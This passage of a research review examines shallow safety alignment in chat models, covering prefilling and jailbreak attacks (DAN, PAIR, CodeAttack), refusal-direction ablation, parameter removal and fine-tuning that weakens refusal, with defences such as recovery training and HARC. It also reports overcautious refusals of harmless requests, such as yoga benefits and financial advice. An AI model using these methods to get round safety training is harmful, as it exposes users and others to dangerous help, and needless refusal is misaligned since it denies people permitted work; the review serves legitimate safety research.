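The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A(v) is the chat model's probability that v comes next, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and B(v) is the base model's. If the two models assign the same probability to every token, the divergence is zero.

Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, "I" and "Sure". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence of the chat model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(4.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.125), or about 1.15. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model might split its probability 0.52 to 0.48 between two words while the base model splits it evenly, which gives a divergence of only 0.0008.

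For both Llama and Gemma, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Given a harmful answer already under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer with probability 0.6 and, having started, completes it with probability 0.9, so it gives the harmful answer 54% of the time. If safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the model gives the harmful answer less than once in 1,000 tries. It would pass a safety test with a nearly perfect refusal rate, but it would still complete 90% of the harmful answers it starts.

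### When an answer doesn't open with a refusal

Researchers can measure that second probability by giving a model the beginning of a harmful answer and letting it continue. Five tokens were enough to remove most of the Llama 2 chat model's protection, and 42.1% of its answers were harmful. The figure rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty.

Later models had the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that 25 tokens of a harmful answer could cut refusals of AdvBench requests from about 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. They counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the next 50 tokens, so an answer that stopped being harmful without using one would have counted as a failure to refuse.

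An answer that starts with a refusal can still become harmful. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) inserted a short harmful passage partway through refusals. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B then produced harmful answers more than 75% of the time, even when the passage came many tokens into the refusal. A refusal count based on a word list would include many of these answers.

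These tests let the researcher write text that the model would normally write itself, which users of many chat services can't do. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users get harmful help. But a model can also depart from its usual opening by chance, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. When Qi and colleagues varied the sampling settings and drew many samples, the model's ASR on HEx-PHI rose from close to zero under standard settings to 54.9%.

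### Why training stops at the first words

Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training seldom includes answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally begin them with bomb-making instructions. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores only what the model writes. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful beginning, so training can't penalise how it would continue from one.

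*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that training can affect the choice of a token only to the extent that the choice changes the expected harm, which is the harm a grader would expect from the finished answer given the tokens so far. If a model is equally likely to open with "I", for an expected harm of 0.02, or with "Sure", for an expected harm of 0.90, the average is 0.46 and either choice moves it by 0.44. Young measures the influence of a position by the average squared change, which is 0.19 here. Thirty tokens into a refusal, every plausible next word may leave the expected harm at 0.02. In that case, the influence and the training signal are both zero.

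Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point in an answer after which nothing changes the expected harm. If there is such a point, the standard objective provides no training signal beyond it, regardless of how much data the developer uses or how long training lasts. On this account, shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and only a different objective would deepen it. However, the proof treats harm as a fixed score for the finished text and considers one prompt at a time. Real answers may also lack a sharp horizon, in which case later tokens would get a weak signal instead of none.

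Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which can already continue a refusal once one has started. The later tokens of an example refusal therefore teach it almost nothing, and training adjusts the early ones. Their proof assumes that the base model gives each later token a probability close to 1. The probabilities they measured levelled off at around 0.5, which supports the general tendency but not the strict assumption. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also trace the problem to a training signal that weakens along the answer, but they describe the resulting learning as incomplete, whereas Young considers it optimal.

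### Training models to turn back

The obvious remedy is to train the model on examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to produce the refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and otherwise it came at the start of the response. To keep the model's other behaviour stable, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with answers the model had given before this fine-tuning.

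| Harmful tokens already in place | Harmful answers, original chat model | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped against attacks that it hadn't included. On AdvBench, the attack success rate of a method that searches for disruptive text to add to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's general usefulness fell only slightly. When judges compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, they preferred its answers 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after.

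Later tests found limits to this recovery. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues gave a version of Gemma 2 9B the same kind of training and had it continue from 500 tokens of a harmful answer. It refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary chat model, but it still continued about half the answers. Lyu and colleagues found that the training's effect also depended on where the harmful text appeared. After training on harmful openings, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 9.0% of the time when 50 harmful tokens came at the start, but 22.3% of the time when they interrupted a refusal. Training on interruptions at many positions reduced the rate for interrupted refusals to 3.4%, while the rate for harmful openings was 11.0%.

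Other methods also affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the probability of each token in an unsafe answer. For tokens 20 to 100, a staged training scheme raised the average drop in log probability from 3.3 to 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, a typical harmful token became about 8,100 times less likely than in the unaligned model, compared with 27 times under the baseline training. Because even the baseline lowered the probability of these later tokens, the result is more consistent with a training signal that fades gradually than with one that stops abruptly. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones.

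A high divergence late in an answer doesn't prove deep alignment, however. A model uses the same weights at every position, so an update aimed at the first token also shifts its later predictions. Young shows that this can raise the divergence without making the model more likely to return to a refusal, and recommends measuring this probability of recovery directly, from several points in a harmful answer. By that standard, the drop in the probability of harmful tokens is more informative than a divergence alone, because it at least shows which way the predictions moved.

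Qi and colleagues' other remedy protects the first few tokens of an answer without extending safety training to later ones. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised Llama 2's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's probabilities had shifted most at the first few tokens. They therefore changed the fine-tuning objective to resist departures from the original chat model, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly after that. After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the model had an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary objective. When the model was fine-tuned on a harmless task, summarising dialogues, the new objective cut the ASR from 23.4% to 3.2% and barely affected the quality of the summaries. It reduced performance more on grade-school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

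This method is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but it makes the refusal rate less informative because it preserves the tokens that the rate depends on. A tester who saw a stable refusal rate after such fine-tuning would learn very little about whether the rest of the model's behaviour had changed.

### Recognition that continues during a harmful answer

A model that continues a harmful answer may no longer detect the harm, or may detect it and continue anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* offers evidence for the second explanation. The researchers took harmless and harmful conversations and cut off the answers at regular intervals. At each cut, they read the model's hidden states at the last token of the answer so far. They also reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn and read the hidden states at one of its tokens.

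On a two-dimensional map of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, the harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of the answer. As the answers grew longer, the two groups separated clearly at the inserted marker but became more mixed at the last written token. Linear probes applied to the marker classified more than 99.5% of the samples correctly in every model family tested, compared with about 67% for labeling everything harmless. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues think the information collects at the marker because safety training has repeatedly linked the marker with the decision to refuse.

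By that stage, though, the harmful answer is part of the model's input. A probe may be detecting harmful wording in the answer, so its result is weak evidence of whether the model understood the request. The overlap at the start is also hard to interpret, because a two-dimensional map discards most of the information in a hidden state.

The researchers have better evidence that the model itself can act on what the probe reads. They inserted the marker and let the model write up to 20 more tokens, without using the probe. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, although without the marker it had mostly failed to refuse after 100. The weights and the harmful text were unchanged, so the model could evidently still respond to the harm but had little occasion to do so while continuing its own sentence. In a version of DeepSeek with weaker safety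 training, the marker restored fewer refusals, though the probe still flagged nearly every harmful answer. That model often continued harmful answers even though its hidden states distinguished them from harmless text.

### Deciding before the answer begins

If a few early tokens settle the whole answer, a developer can use them for an explicit decision. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an assessment of what the user wants and whether it could cause harm, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They targeted harmful requests that an attacker spreads over several turns. One version of the training rewards the model when its decision matches the conversation's known label, harmful or harmless, so it needs no judge.

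Across five sets of such conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Refusals also rose on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. Llama still replied safely to only 58.5% of conversations written by human attackers.

To find out where training had acted, Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one told to use the three-part format. The KL divergence between them was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. The researchers then replaced the decision with either "refuse" or "comply". With "refuse", even the untrained models gave safe replies in all 104 test conversations, much as an apology had made base models look safe. With "comply", the untrained models became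 much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer than them, so training had changed more than the label. But when harmful text followed a decision to refuse, the trained models' protection wore off, gradually in Llama and quickly in Qwen.

A correct written assessment of the user's intent may show understanding that a refusal rate doesn't measure, but in experiments by Ma and colleagues it did little to stop harmful replies unless the model also committed to act on it. When they trained a model to write the assessment without the decision line, it did worse against human attackers than the original model with no defence. Removing the assessment and keeping the decision did much less damage. It mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests, which suggests that the assessment helps the model decide more accurately.

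Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, also seem to decide early whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open models with up to 20 billion parameters. A linear probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations seldom led to different outcomes. Between 15% and 34% of the chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards helping, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no detectable effect on the answer.

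An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are plainly harmful or harmless. The probe in this study predicted refusal, so it doesn't show whether the model had recognised harm. Still, the results make a model's written reasoning weak evidence of why it refused. They also suggest caution about training meant to make models deliberate. One such method cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%, so at least part of the gain came from refusing more requests of every kind.

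### What a shallow refusal implies about understanding

A model that refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones has to tell them apart before it writes its first word. It could do this by working out what the user intends or by reacting to single words. Either way, it could differ sharply from its base version at the first token and hardly at all at the fiftieth. The depth of alignment describes where training changed the model's behaviour within an answer, not how the model reads the request.

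*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings and doesn't establish that safety training changes only a model's style. A model that finishes a harmful answer may still have recognised the harm but never learned to stop once it had started answering.

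## Separate signals for harm and for refusal inside the model

A model can continue a harmful answer even while its hidden states distinguish that answer from harmless text. Recognising harm and refusing to help therefore seem to be distinct inside the model. Experiments since 2024 have found at least two signals, although they overlap in some layers, and some ways of damaging one also damage the other. If recognition and refusal shared a single signal, fewer refusals would mean less recognition, and the refusal rate would measure understanding fairly well.

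### A direction that controls refusal

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, so researchers treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of those numbers, and a state can lie far along it or hardly at all. Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that governs refusal. They averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

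r = (mean hidden state, harmful requests) − (mean hidden state, harmless requests)

If each state had only two numbers, group averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give a difference of r = (2, 0), so only the first number would separate the two groups.

They calculated this difference in every layer, at each template token after the request, producing many candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on another set of requests while changing little else. The calculation compares harmful requests with harmless ones, but they chose the direction for its effect on refusal, so it could represent either harm or refusal.

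Hidden states can also differ along a direction between two groups of requests without that direction influencing the answers. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the hidden states of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, as they processed requests. Removing the part of each hidden state along the direction made the models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that it couldn't provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

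That reply is hard to interpret. The added direction may have made the model represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model refuse and then give the kind of reason that usually follows a refusal.

The direction also only partly controlled refusal in some models. With it removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a set of HarmBench requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but to only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with the default one. Something besides this direction seems to have kept Llama 2 from giving more harmful answers when it had its default prompt.

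### Several directions for refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that the direction isn't unique. They used an optimiser, rather than averaging hidden states, to search for directions that passed both the removal and addition tests without changing ordinary answers. In every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, they found sets of up to five directions at right angles to one another. Mixing the directions in a set in any positive proportions generally gave another direction that controlled refusal. They call the family of such mixtures a cone. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions to the cone, especially in smaller models.

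Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, a second one at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the other's strength unchanged in every layer. They trained directions to meet this stricter standard and found several that still controlled refusal, though each tended to do so less well than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the averaged direction. The search used the same example answers throughout, so it may have missed other mechanisms.

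These results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because one direction can be enough to switch most refusals on or off even though others contribute. But the model may still refuse when the signal along the averaged direction is weak, because another direction can produce the refusal. The averaged direction also captures things other than refusal. Removing it lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while removing an optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4.

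### Harm at one token, refusal at another

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines whether the refusal direction represents harm at all. The researchers had noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing. Those tokens contain no information about the request, so they apparently help turn what the model has already processed into a refusal.

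Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing these two groups can't separate harm from refusal. The researchers instead used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, none of which contained a jailbreak. For each request, they checked whether the model's hidden state was closer to its typical state for refused harmful requests or for answered harmless ones.

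| Where they read the state | Harmful requests that the model answered | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Request's last token | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Template's last token | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the last token of the request, the model's hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, regardless of whether the model then refuses. A few tokens later, they group by whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, but only the request's last token showed grouping by harmfulness in all their models.

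The paper raises an objection to its interpretation of the second row. The states at the template's last token might still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly. The model could have misclassified a harmful request as harmless by then and answered it for that reason. Looking at where the states lie can't rule this out.

To test the idea by intervention, the researchers needed a direction for harm as well. They subtracted the averages again, this time at the request's last token, and called the result the harmfulness direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

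cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the directions (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 0.71. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

### The reply inversion test

Pushing the hidden states of a harmless request along either direction made the models refuse it, so counting refusals couldn't show that the two directions did different things. To distinguish them, the researchers asked after each request whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Because "Certainly" normally signals agreement and "No" normally signals refusal, this reversed the usual link between harm and refusal.

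| Request | No push | Pushed along the harmfulness direction | Pushed towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (pushed towards harmful) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (pushed towards harmless) | "No" |

The entries show the typical result, though individual answers varied. Pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed the model's verdict both ways. Pushing towards refusal mostly didn't change the verdict on harmless requests, which the researchers take as a sign that the underlying judgement stayed the same.

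The cake example alone is weak evidence for that. "No" is the correct answer about a cake, but it is also a refusing word, so a push towards refusal would produce it however the model judged the request. The bomb example is more informative because, if the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The model switched to "No" instead, so the direction seems to promote refusing words regardless of the question. The model's answer therefore no longer reveals its judgement while the direction is being added. The test is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, but weaker evidence that the judgement survives a push towards refusal.

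In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words of refusal. The researcher expected that, without the forced choice, some answers would decline outright and others would amount to "No". The discussion didn't settle whether models represent the idea of declining or only the words for it.

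The harmfulness direction varies more across categories of harm than the refusal direction does. A harmfulness direction averaged over requests about weapons and fraud could therefore give a weak reading for harassment, even in a model that recognises harassment well.

### What disguised requests do to the two signals

The same researchers measured both signals on successful jailbreaks, including persuasive rewordings and prompts with disruptive text added. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. In those cases, the attack success rate (ASR) counts responses where the model internally represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. The researchers also used the harm signal to build a detector called Latent Guard.

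Other disguises lower the harm signal too. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks that had succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. DAN asks the model to play a character without rules, PAIR uses a second model to reword the request, and CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task.

| Request | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
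|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Low | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

The last three rows all count as successes in an ASR, although the model's internal state was different in each. The model detected the harm before it started to answer with DAN, but apparently not with PAIR or CodeAttack. Training a model to act on the harm it detects might help against DAN, but PAIR and CodeAttack would first require better detection.

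The PAIR result is puzzling because the refusal signal was high and the model helped anyway. This doesn't fit the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Perhaps one of the other refusal directions mattered more, or perhaps the direction has its main influence at a layer other than 27, where the researchers took these readings. The choice of layer does affect how separate the signals look. In this 32-layer model, the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned around layer 12, where they could reasonably be mistaken for one signal, and nearly at right angles by layer 27.

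Both signals returned while the model was answering, but the refusal signal didn't stop the answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. But as with the probes used partway through a harmful answer, the harm signal may come from the answer's harmful wording. The plotted values may also exaggerate the recovery, because the researchers measured each type of request at the token where its signals peaked.

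### Training the two signals to rise together

HARC is also the name of a training method that Chua and colleagues designed to close the gap between the signals. They measured each signal as the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the corresponding direction, and fine-tuned the model with a penalty whenever either signal was too low on a harmful request:

penalty = max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

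Here m is the target minimum for each signal. If m were 0.5, a request with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 0.4, all from the weak refusal signal. On harmless requests, the penalty applied to any signal above zero. Similar penalties applied to the first 32 tokens of the answer. The training also included example refusals and a term that discouraged changes to harmless answers.

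The formula adds two separate penalties, so it doesn't make either signal depend on the other. Any link between them has to come from the examples, in which both signals should be high or both low. After training, the two directions were much more closely aligned in the layers the method targeted.

The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over four attacks and the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused. RepBend is another method that trains a model's hidden states.

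| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless prompts refused | Qwen 2.5 7B, ASR | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend had the lowest ASR for both models, but the Qwen model trained with it refused every harmless prompt in the set, so its low ASR doesn't show that it could tell which requests were harmful. HARC reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals, as better use of a harm signal should. It did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, but the penalties on the two signals may not explain all of the improvement, because the ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that protected harmless answers.

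HARC did little against CodeAttack, whose attack success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. The hidden states for these requests stayed close to those for harmless ones. Chua and colleagues say the method can strengthen an existing harm signal but can't create one, so the training had almost no effect on requests with neither a harm signal nor a refusal signal. Yet their formula gives a large penalty to harmful requests with neither signal. A more likely reason may be that the training examples included too few requests disguised as code.

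The penalties during the answer seem less important for security than the analysis of the returning signals suggests. Versions of HARC that acted only on the request, or only on the answer, reduced harmful answers about as much on average as the full method, though they refused more harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to break the protection.

### Removing the ability to give harmful answers

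Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied how language models are organised by removing some of their parameters (weights) and testing which abilities were lost and which remained. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, excluded those important for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-ranked of the rest to zero. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

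They then measured four abilities: generating harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting which requests are harmful. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with separate detection results for harmful and harmless requests.

| Ability | Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
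| Generation | StrongREJECT score, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | Harmful requests refused, by key words | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Explanation | Quality rated by a language model, 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Detection | Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Detection | Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |

Harmful generation almost disappeared, while the other abilities remained largely intact. However, Llama misclassified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, compared with 2% before.

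Removing an equal number of random parameters of similar size had almost no effect, so the result depended on which ones the researchers chose. The same method removed factual knowledge less cleanly, damaging other abilities in proportion. Parameters linked to one kind of harm also mattered for others. For example, removing those linked to malware reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Different kinds of harmful answers therefore seem to depend partly on the same parameters, even though the harmfulness direction varies by category.

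To measure generation, explanation and detection, the researchers had to supply the opening of the models' answers. Otherwise the altered Qwen model refused 99% of the requests to explain a harm and 91% of the questions about whether a request was harmful. When given an opening, it explained harms fairly well and classified about nine in ten requests correctly, although its refusals alone would have suggested that it had lost nearly all ability to reason about harm. The explanation score is an imperfect measure of whether the model recognizes harm, because the published examples tell it that the request is harmful and ask why.

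The models also became more cautious about harmless topics close to harmful ones. Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary requests for financial advice, up from 2.3%. Qwen 2.5 14B apologised in 73.0% of its answers but generally still gave the advice.

#### The double dissociation

If damage destroys one ability and spares another, the first may just be easier to destroy. Orgad and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, removing parameters linked to refusal. Llama's refusals fell from 85% to 6% and Qwen's from 100% to 4%, while both models still produced harmful answers, with StrongREJECT scores of 0.73 and 0.78. Each ability could be lost while the other remained. This pattern, which neurologists call a double dissociation, is strong evidence that generating harmful answers and refusing harmful requests depend on at least partly different parameters.

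The removed parameters were necessary for harmful answers, in the sense that the models gave few without them. They weren't sufficient, because a model that keeps only those parameters stops working altogether. Even the necessity has limits, since further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability to give harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues describe their refusal direction as both necessary and sufficient, but it too is sufficient only inside a model that otherwise works.

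#### Whether safety training created the separation

Orgad and colleagues found that harmful generation was easier to isolate in models with safety training than in their base versions. They tested one model, OLMo 3 7B, at successive training stages. From supervised fine-tuning onwards, they also tested it with refusal disabled, so that extra refusals couldn't explain the result. In these tests, with a loss of at most 10 percentage points on a trivia test, removing parameters reduced the harmfulness score by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between answers.

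This counts against the strictest version of shallow alignment, in which safety training changes only the opening of an answer. Some of the training seems to have reorganised how the model produces harmful text. But the training stages differed in more than their safety data, so it isn't clear what caused the change.

### Losing refusal without losing recognition, and the reverse

The double dissociation separates refusing from generating but not from recognising, for which the results are less clear. Orgad and colleagues removed parameters linked to refusal using two methods, one of which removed about 2,600 times as many parameters as the other. In Qwen, they also removed parameters linked to detection.

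| Model | Parameters removed | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests called harmful | Harmless requests called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 85% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal, small set | 6% | 99% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal, large set | 11% | 99% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Refusal, small set | 4% | 63% | 100% |
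| Qwen 2.5 14B | Refusal, large set | 19% | 18% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Detection | 81% | 0% | 100% |

With the small set removed, both models lost nearly all their refusals but could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. Their accuracy, the average of the last two columns, was about 80% each, compared with 50% for guessing. With the large set removed, Qwen's accuracy fell to 53%, and its explanations no longer made sense. It objected to a request about pirating software by saying that "pirate software" was ambiguous and might mean games about pirates. Yet Qwen refused 19% of harmful requests with the large set removed and 4% with the small set removed, so its refusal rate was higher when it was worse at recognizing harm.

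The last row shows the reverse. After losing the parameters linked to detection, Qwen called none of the harmful requests harmful but still refused 81% of them. It may still have recognised harm and only lost the ability to answer "yes", since it answered "no" to nearly every question about harmfulness. Its average on a set of general language tests also fell, from 0.66 to 0.51. In Llama, the researchers couldn't remove detection without severely damaging the model's general use of language, so the separation isn't equally clean in every model.

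A model's refusal rate can therefore fall from 85% to 6% while the model still flags 99% of harmful requests when asked, and a model with an 81% refusal rate can flag none.

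## What happens to harm recognition when fine-tuning weakens refusal

Companies usually adapt a chat model by fine-tuning it on their own data, which often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests even when the data are harmless. The lower refusal rate doesn't show whether the model has stopped recognising harm or still recognises it and helps anyway.

Cao and colleagues tested models fine-tuned on ordinary data and found that the harm signal at the end of the request survived in all of them. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, compared models they had deliberately made harmful. Some still rated harmful requests as harmful, but others no longer did. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the models that stopped recognising harm had also lost much of their general ability.

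### A bank robbery request after two kinds of training

Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of it on datasets that don't suggest robbing banks is acceptable. The copy trained on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, began to write a plan for the robbery. The other copy, trained on 1,600 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, still refused.

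Linear probes then measured how harmful the request looked in each model's hidden states. On the probe scale, 0 is the original model's average score for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the request's last token, the probe still classified the bank robbery request as harmful in both fine-tuned copies. A few tokens later, at the template's last token just before the answer, the request scored 1.02 in the original model, 1.01 in the maths-trained copy and 0.52 in the Alpaca-trained copy, which helped with the request.

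### How the researchers compared 138 models

Cao and colleagues repeated this comparison with eight chat models from five families. Besides Alpaca and GSM8K, they trained on Dolly (more general instructions), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times using LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. This produced 120 fine-tuned models. They produced another 18 by updating all the weights of two of the models.

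The researchers counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. The general and programming instructions caused most of the weakening. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, while GSM8K did so only in OLMo 2 13B. Runs that differed only in their random seed could end up 26 points apart in harmful compliance, so a single run is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

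A probe trained on the original model and then frozen tests whether a fine-tuned model still holds information about harmfulness in its original form. A new probe trained on each fine-tuned model would show only that the model's hidden states still separate harmful from harmless requests in some way. Fine-tuning might have rearranged the information so that later layers no longer respond to it.

AUROC is a poor measure of gradual change here, because it was already close to its maximum of 1 in the original models. The researchers therefore also measured how far apart the two groups' scores were:

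d′ = (mean score, harmful requests − mean score, harmless requests) / spread of scores within the groups

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

Suppose the two averages are 16 points apart in the original model and the spread is 2, so d′ is 8. If fine-tuning narrows the gap to 8.5 and widens the spread to 2.6, d′ falls to 3.3 and retention is 0.41. The AUROC would still be about 0.99 if the scores followed a bell curve, because a harmful request would rarely score below a harmless one.

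### Intact at the request, weaker before the answer

The table compares the frozen probes at the two positions. Retention figures are medians.

| Measure | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Retention, refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Retention, refusal kept | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Lowest AUROC in any of the 138 models | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, refusal weakened | At most 3% | 39% (median) |

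The most compliant model, a version of Ministral 8B trained on Code-Alpaca, helped with 91.7% of harmful requests. Its retention at the request's last token was 1.03, meaning the probe separated harmful and harmless requests slightly better than before training. In the models with weakened refusal, training typically moved the hidden state at that token by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but the two kinds of request remained separated along the probe's direction.

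At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless requests stayed where they were. Retention there was lower in models whose harmful compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 models. The same pattern appeared among the requests to a single model, as in these three from the Alpaca version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair of numbers gives the score before and after fine-tuning.

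| Request | Request's last token | Template's last token | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for collecting email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Helps |
| Stealing personal information for fraud | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Refuses |
| Growing drug-resistant bacteria at home | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Advises against it |

The model can decline a request even when the score is low. The signal for the bacteria request had mostly disappeared, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal.

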